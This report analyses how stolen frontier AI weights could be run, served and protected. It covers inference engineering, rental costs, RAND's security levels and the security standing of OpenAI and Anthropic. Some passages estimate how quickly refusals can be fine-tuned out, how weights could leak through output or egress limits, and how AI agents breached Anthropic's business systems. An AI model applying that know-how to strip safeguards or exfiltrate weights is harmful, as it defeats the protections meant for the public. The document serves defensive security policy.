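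A thief with only K3's weights, and no published code for any similar model, would have had to repeat much of this work without Moonshot's help. Nobody has measured how long that would take. A skilled team might need weeks or months, but public AI models can now do some of the programming, and Moonshot's model card lists optimising chip routines among K3's own uses.

A thief who has broken into a machine that runs the model can also find the inference code, tokenizer and configuration there, so the need for them is a much weaker obstacle. These files are tiny next to the weights, so an egress limit that holds back the weights for years may let these files out within days. The code may still not suit the thief's hardware, because code written for one kind of chip often needs substantial changes to run well on another. Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms in 2025, according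 to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

### Faults that are hard to notice

A badly configured model can still write fluent text. *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, found that lower accuracy was the most common symptom, appearing in 43.8 percent of reported issues. About a quarter of the errors came from incorrect settings or from code that defined the model's architecture wrongly, the mistakes a thief without documentation would be most likely to make.

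The loss can be large. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which one model's score on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points when five programs ran the same weights on the same hardware. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B lost ten points on the same test when it ran on a program called Ollama. Most differences were smaller, and the ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons.

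Legitimate hosts have similar trouble. *DiFR* (2025) found substantial differences among companies offering Llama 3.1 8B, though some may have come from harmless choices of tokenizer or chat format. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI reports widespread differences between its own service and outside hosts of its models. Many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks words. Moonshot now publishes tests that hosts can run in about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

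A model's tool use is especially easy to break because each model learns its own conventions for calling tools, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. Before the open model Apertus 1.5 was released, one of the fifteen organisations testing it found that a faulty setting let the larger version keep generating text after requesting a tool and invent the tool's result (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). An agent with this fault could appear to be making progress while its work was worthless.

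The agent software around the model seems easier to replace. K3 scored 67.5 on one programming benchmark with Moonshot's own agent program and 67.3 with a different one. Number formats can be replaced too, at least when the developer documents them. Outsiders converted most of K3's weights to another 4-bit format, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* reports no significant loss on four benchmarks.

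Someone who steals a model that is on sale can easily check for faults in how they run it by sending the same questions to the developer's service and comparing the answers. A thief can't do this with an unreleased model. Even a developer with full documentation can miss problems for weeks. InfoQ reported that three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. A thief may accept a similar loss of quality, but a company selling the model would lose customers.

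### The cost of one copy and of millions of users

The minimum number of chips depends on how much memory each one has.

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

A model with 1.8 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,800 GB. An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 GB of memory.

1,800 ÷ 141 = 12.8, so 13 chips

Thirteen chips leave only 33 GB for the text the model is working on and its intermediate results. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so a practical minimum is sixteen chips, which leaves 456 GB. At 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on one server.

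The prices in the table come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and from two smaller providers, Spheron and Hyperstack. The AWS pricing was due for an update in October 2026. Spheron's price is for spot capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. The yearly figures assume constant use at the same price.

| Model | Chips | Provider | Per hour | Per year |
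|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 16 H200s | AWS | $95.52 | $840,000 |
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 8 H200s | AWS | $47.76 | $420,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | AWS | $112.32 | $980,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | Spheron | $53.92 | $470,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | Hyperstack | $64.00 | $560,000 |

Current AWS prices may be higher. By October 11, AWS's price for the older H100 chip was 15 percent above the one on that list, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A serious user would also want more memory than the minimum. One configuration in NVIDIA's deployment guide for K3 uses 32 H200s, which together have nearly three times as much memory as the weights take up.

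RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, still looks reasonable. On one server with eight B300s, Umans measured 552 output tokens a second across 16 simultaneous requests, each with about eight times as much input as output. That comes to 18 million tokens an hour, input and output together. At the two B300 prices in the table, a million tokens cost about $3 to $6.

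Serving millions of people is far more expensive than running one copy of K3, for which a thief needs only one server. A popular model might need about 6,100 replicas, according to the earlier middle estimate from Google's traffic. If each replica occupied a server with eight B300s, the rent would be $6 billion a year at AWS's price, or $2.9 billion at Spheron's. The total would be higher if the replicas ran no faster than Umans' server. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this covers more than answering customers' requests. That sum would rent about 40,000 of AWS's B300 servers for the quarter.

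Money may not be enough to get thousands of servers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour.

### Removing the safeguards

A thief running a private copy can leave out any safeguards that are separate from the model, such as filters and logs. The developer trains refusals into the weights, but Nevo says a thief can fine-tune the refusals away too.

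Training a stolen model to stop refusing requests takes much less computation than training a model from scratch, because the knowledge is already in the weights. Suppose it takes 1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. Umans' server handled about 5,000 tokens a second, so it could process them all in under seven minutes. Training on text takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it, so the training would take about 20 minutes. A real attempt would take longer, since training also needs more memory and the first try might fail or damage the model's other abilities. The thief could save memory by training a small adapter instead of the full weights. Interconnects warned that a common version of this method, which works on a compressed model, doesn't match full fine-tuning, but removing refusals is probably easier than teaching new skills.

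Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone changes the software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a comparison in which the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) varied by 8.9 points on identical weights.

Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, the thief has to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes expertise that many criminals lack. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, leaving out such data may be the only safeguard that still seriously hinders a thief after the theft.

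### Which missing piece stops which thief

A criminal group that wants to run one unmonitored copy can afford the hardware. Renting a B300 server for a month costs about $81,000 at AWS's price, well within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate's operation. Engineering is the more likely obstacle, especially if the group has only the weights of a model with a new architecture. If it also has the inference code, or if open software already supports a similar model, a few competent engineers may be enough.

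A company that wants to sell the model needs thousands of chips and software that works reliably for every customer. A startup would probably lack the chips, while an established developer may already have both. Selling the model openly would also risk lawsuits and give the owner a chance to recognise it.

The company could avoid most of these problems by using the stolen model privately to train its own. The distillation of Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved perhaps 32 billion tokens. At the speed Umans measured, 100 servers with eight B300s each could generate that many in about a week, for roughly $1.8 million at AWS's price. A shortage of chips for serving customers therefore wouldn't protect the model from a rival that only wanted training data.

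For a state that wants a workforce of AI agents, the supply of chips limits how many it can run. Umans' best arrangement, with sixteen B300s, handled 64 requests at once and still gave each user at least 32 tokens a second. At that rate:

| Agents working at once | B300 chips | Rent per year at AWS's price |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | $2 million |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | $310 million |
| 1 million | 250,000 | $31 billion |

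These figures are rough. Umans tested requests with only 8,192 tokens of input. Agents often work with far more, but they also pause while their tools run. A major power could probably find 2,500 suitable chips, but 250,000 would be difficult for a country under export controls. Export controls on chips can therefore limit the damage from a theft even though they can't prevent it.

A state or rival developer that wants to train the model further needs much more memory than it would for inference. A common method of updating every weight stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its latest correction and running records of earlier corrections. For 1.8 trillion parameters, that is 28.8 TB, not counting working memory, which would require 205 H200s, compared with 13 for inference. Training at a useful speed would require many more.

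Further training also takes know-how, and the weights contain few of the research methods used to develop the model. A government without an experienced AI laboratory could run the stolen model but might struggle to improve it. One that has such a laboratory, with its own chips and researchers, already has almost everything else it needs, and is also among the attackers most capable of stealing well-guarded weights.

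## What level of protection these properties allow

RAND designed SL4 and SL5, the two highest of its five security levels, to stop theft by states. How close a company can get to these levels depends on how it uses the model, because a copy in a vault has different weaknesses from one that answers millions of questions a day.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

Even at SL3, RAND tells companies to assume that attackers have unexpected access, for instance through a dishonest employee. At SL4, companies also have to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights.

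| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Dedicated machines in a few central places | Physically separate machines with a few hardware-controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices similar to HSMs |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hardware | From suppliers with a good security record | Audited down to the source code | Made in-house or by an exceptionally trusted supplier, with mathematical proof that key parts work as designed |
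| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100, at least ten with experience of state attackers | Also searches for unknown flaws in the products the company uses |
| Conflicts with other goals | Sensitive actions wait for a security review | The security team can veto product and network decisions | A service stays down if repairing it would break a security rule |

A layer counts as independent only if it should still protect the weights after every other layer has failed. RAND requires so many layers because states collect zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. At the top price, the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would buy four, and the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation would buy 400. States also find their own, and RAND cites an earlier study in which half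 of the zero-days stayed unknown to outsiders for at least five years.

Suppose an attacker has a chance p of defeating each of n layers, and a chance c of finding one route around them all, such as a bribed administrator with authority over every layer. The chance of a theft is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

| Layers | Chance of theft if p = 50% and c = 0 | Chance of theft if p = 50% and c = 2% |
|---|---|---|
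| 2 | 25% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 2.4% |

With eight layers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from attacks that bypass them. This helps explain why SL5 adds rules about people and suppliers as well as more barriers. Armed guards watch the protected machines, nobody works with them alone, and staff inspect them about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables.

SL5's isolated network may release at most 50 GB a month by any route, including disks and paper. For a 1 TB model, that is 12 times SL4's yearly cap on network traffic, which still applies, so nearly all of it would have to leave on disks that several people had approved. RAND expected companies to train and study models on such a network but to run every production copy in sealed devices. It knew of no such device in 2024, when it judged SL5 impossible. (It also asked for an enclosure that meets level 6 of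 the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.)

RAND describes the costs in terms of staff and lost productivity, not money. Under SL3's 5 percent rule, a company with 5,000 employees would need a security team of 250, more than the 100 specified for SL4. At $500,000 per person, that team would cost $125 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual computing spending at the rate Sacra reported for the third quarter of 2026. Lost research time could matter far more. A company whose research ran 10 percent slower would fall about five weeks further behind an unrestricted rival every year.

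### Four ways of keeping a model

The levels in this table are rough estimates based on RAND's requirements, for a company that is willing to pay.

| How the company keeps the model | Properties that still help | Weakest route | Plausible today | Plausible with new hardware and buildings | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived offline | Few copies, no need to load them, falling value | Custodians of the disks and keys, or a forgotten copy | SL4 | SL5, probably with government help | Nobody can use the model |
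| Used only by staff | Large size, few sites, no public connection | Employees and AI agents with access | SL3 | SL4, and later SL5 | Slower research |
| Served to the public | Few stored copies, users who need only answers | Serving machines, cloud companies' staff and the answers themselves | SL3 | Most of SL4 | Redesigned data centres and fewer cloud partners |
| Installed on a customer's premises | Users who need only answers | The customer's own staff | SL2, or more at a well-guarded government site | SL3 or SL4 in a sealed device | Waiting for the device, or selling a weaker model |

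An archived model is the easiest to protect because no machine has to decrypt it. Storing it also requires no AI chips, which removes one of the largest gaps RAND found in auditing hardware. The file's size offers little protection, since someone can carry the disk away, but the company can compensate by keeping the encrypted disk and its key in different places under different people. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting each one, and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.25 percent. This protection is lost if one custodian has access to both or an old checkpoint remains on a research server.

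Encryption may also weaken while the disk sits in the vault. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten cryptographic systems, and that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The official advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography suggests that the danger is mainly to the methods computers use to exchange keys. A company that never sends the archive's key over a network would avoid most of that danger. The model might be obsolete by the time anyone could decrypt a stolen archive, but its abilities could still be dangerous.

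A model used only by staff can run at one or two sites with no public connection, but its users still need a lot of output. Suppose 3,000 employees each process 100 million tokens a day, a tenth of it output at 4 bytes per token. The model would send out 120 GB a day, enough to carry 1.5 TB of weights in under two weeks. Compressing the text to 0.09 of its size, the best lossless result for chatbot text, extends this to about four and a half months. A cap on data leaving the machines that hold the weights therefore isn't enough when staff use the model heavily. The engineers and their tools also have to be on an isolated network, so that stolen data has a second barrier to cross. The main remaining danger is an insider with legitimate access, so access ceilings and restricted interfaces matter most here.

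For a popular public model, RAND's SL4 is probably out of reach as written. Even if one busy site compressed its text to 3 percent of its original size, it would send out about 20 TB a year. That is the full size of a 20 TB model, while RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the model's size. A company could still adopt most of the other SL4 measures, and could check a sample of answers for hidden data to compensate for a looser cap. RAND also suspected that ordinary cloud services couldn't meet SL4's isolation rules. At a minimum, the developer's machines would need a separate room, which is hard to arrange in every data centre of several cloud companies.

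On a customer's premises, the developer doesn't control physical access or the staff, and limits on network traffic don't stop someone from opening the machine. RAND's SL3 bars any third-party service from having access to the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to all third parties. An ordinary installation therefore can't exceed SL2, even if the customer means well. In 2024, an employee of such a customer leaked a Mistral model. Until sealed devices are available, a developer can limit the damage by installing only models whose theft it could tolerate. Classified government networks are an exception, because their guards and vetting may be better than the developer's.

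### What has been built or specified since 2024

The most detailed new specification is the draft SL5 standard from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a company can't add them in an emergency. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

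The protected machines would be in windowless rooms shielded against radio signals, behind double doors that admit one person at a time. Any link between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic. Inside the weight enclaves, where the models run, only tested and signed code could run, and nobody could write and run code interactively. AI-generated experiments would run elsewhere on the isolated network. This arrangement is workable for a company's own research, but no part of the network is publicly accessible, so the draft doesn't solve the problem of serving the public at SL5.

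The draft also acknowledges gaps. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect their own memory even from the machine they are plugged into. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for this. A design called Ascend-CC removes that dependence, but it is a research design, not a product companies can order in bulk. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It would also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether this gives much assurance.

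Progress on actual systems is harder to judge. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Neither this work nor Anthropic's October prototype is a working SL5 system, and RAND's sealed device for frontier models still seems to be a proposal.

The timetable may be too slow for the case that worries the draft's supporters most, a company whose AI can do AI research by itself. On the default path, such automation will probably arrive before SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the earliest year in the draft's target. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

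### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed them at or just below SL3, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met even that level. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

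Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2 cannot be seen from outside. Reviewers without access could miss both good defences and bad ones, so an exact rating from such a review deserves little confidence.

Anthropic had already said much the same, so the broader conclusion doesn't depend on the reviewers. Its August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers that combine previously unknown flaws, from what its protections cover. The protections target criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the excluded attackers.

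That scope also supports Rosen's judgement that the company falls short of full SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop dishonest employees with sensitive access, but Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider so broadly that some of them seem to be out of scope.

Anthropic has some strict controls. Only approved programs can run on certain machines, and people with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. But it expects defence to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Blocking other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, also makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

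An intrusion in October 2026 showed how quickly Anthropic's less protected systems could be breached. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems…* (2026), AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

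The outcome is what one would expect if the weights are behind stronger barriers than the business systems. But it is weak evidence, because an intruder who stays in the business systems doesn't test those barriers. Salary records and private messages could still help a spy choose which employee to approach.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. A company that strengthens its security alone gives its rivals an advantage, which is a reason to impose the same requirement on all of them, though it would slow them all.

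### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. The argument is that the weights are large and have to be stored in only a few places. A state can use a flaw unknown to the defenders to get into a machine, but it still has to find the weights, get past a second independent layer and move terabytes out without anyone noticing. Stealing the weights slowly yields an outdated model, and a state that wants to catch up has cheaper options, such as distillation.

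This is reasonable for a model that runs at a few sites with little output. It is much weaker for a public service, because RAND's SL3 caps the output of only some of the systems that can reach the weights. An intruder on the serving machines could send the weights out over those machines' ordinary connection, and a thief who gets everything out in a day need not worry about the model losing value during the theft. A state might also want the dangerous abilities that distillation can't copy.

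Other experts hope to protect weights by redesigning how companies serve models, since users need a model's answers and never its weights. RAND compares the sealed devices proposed for this to the ones that guard the internet's root certificate keys, which are extremely sensitive yet support services used worldwide. Even a corrupt administrator couldn't order such a device to export the weights, and RAND considered this approach far more robust than its other proposals. Its experts also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though they disagreed about almost everything else at the higher levels.

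If the hardware worked, this approach could plausibly stop most state operations, which is all the protection SL4 and SL5 are meant to provide. But it requires thousands of tamper-resistant devices, and current server hardware is far from that standard. Someone who found a flaw inside the device could also still extract the weights slowly through the model's answers.

The most pessimistic experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argue that connected systems are exposed because the machines that hold a public model have to accept requests from strangers at all hours. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Buying from trusted suppliers may not help either. For years, governments around the world bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence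 secretly owned. Even the NSA has lost control of its own attack tools, and a Chinese group used one of them for at least four years before anyone discovered it.

A top state could probably get into almost any connected system eventually, but defence is still worthwhile. RAND estimates that such states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations (its most capable category) a year. If stealing a company's weights requires one of them, the state has to weigh the theft against its other priorities.

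Isolation doesn't guarantee safety either. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used at least four zero-days and reached machines with no internet connection. But its makers only had to get a small program in. Someone stealing weights from an isolated network also has to get terabytes out, which is much harder without a person inside to carry them.
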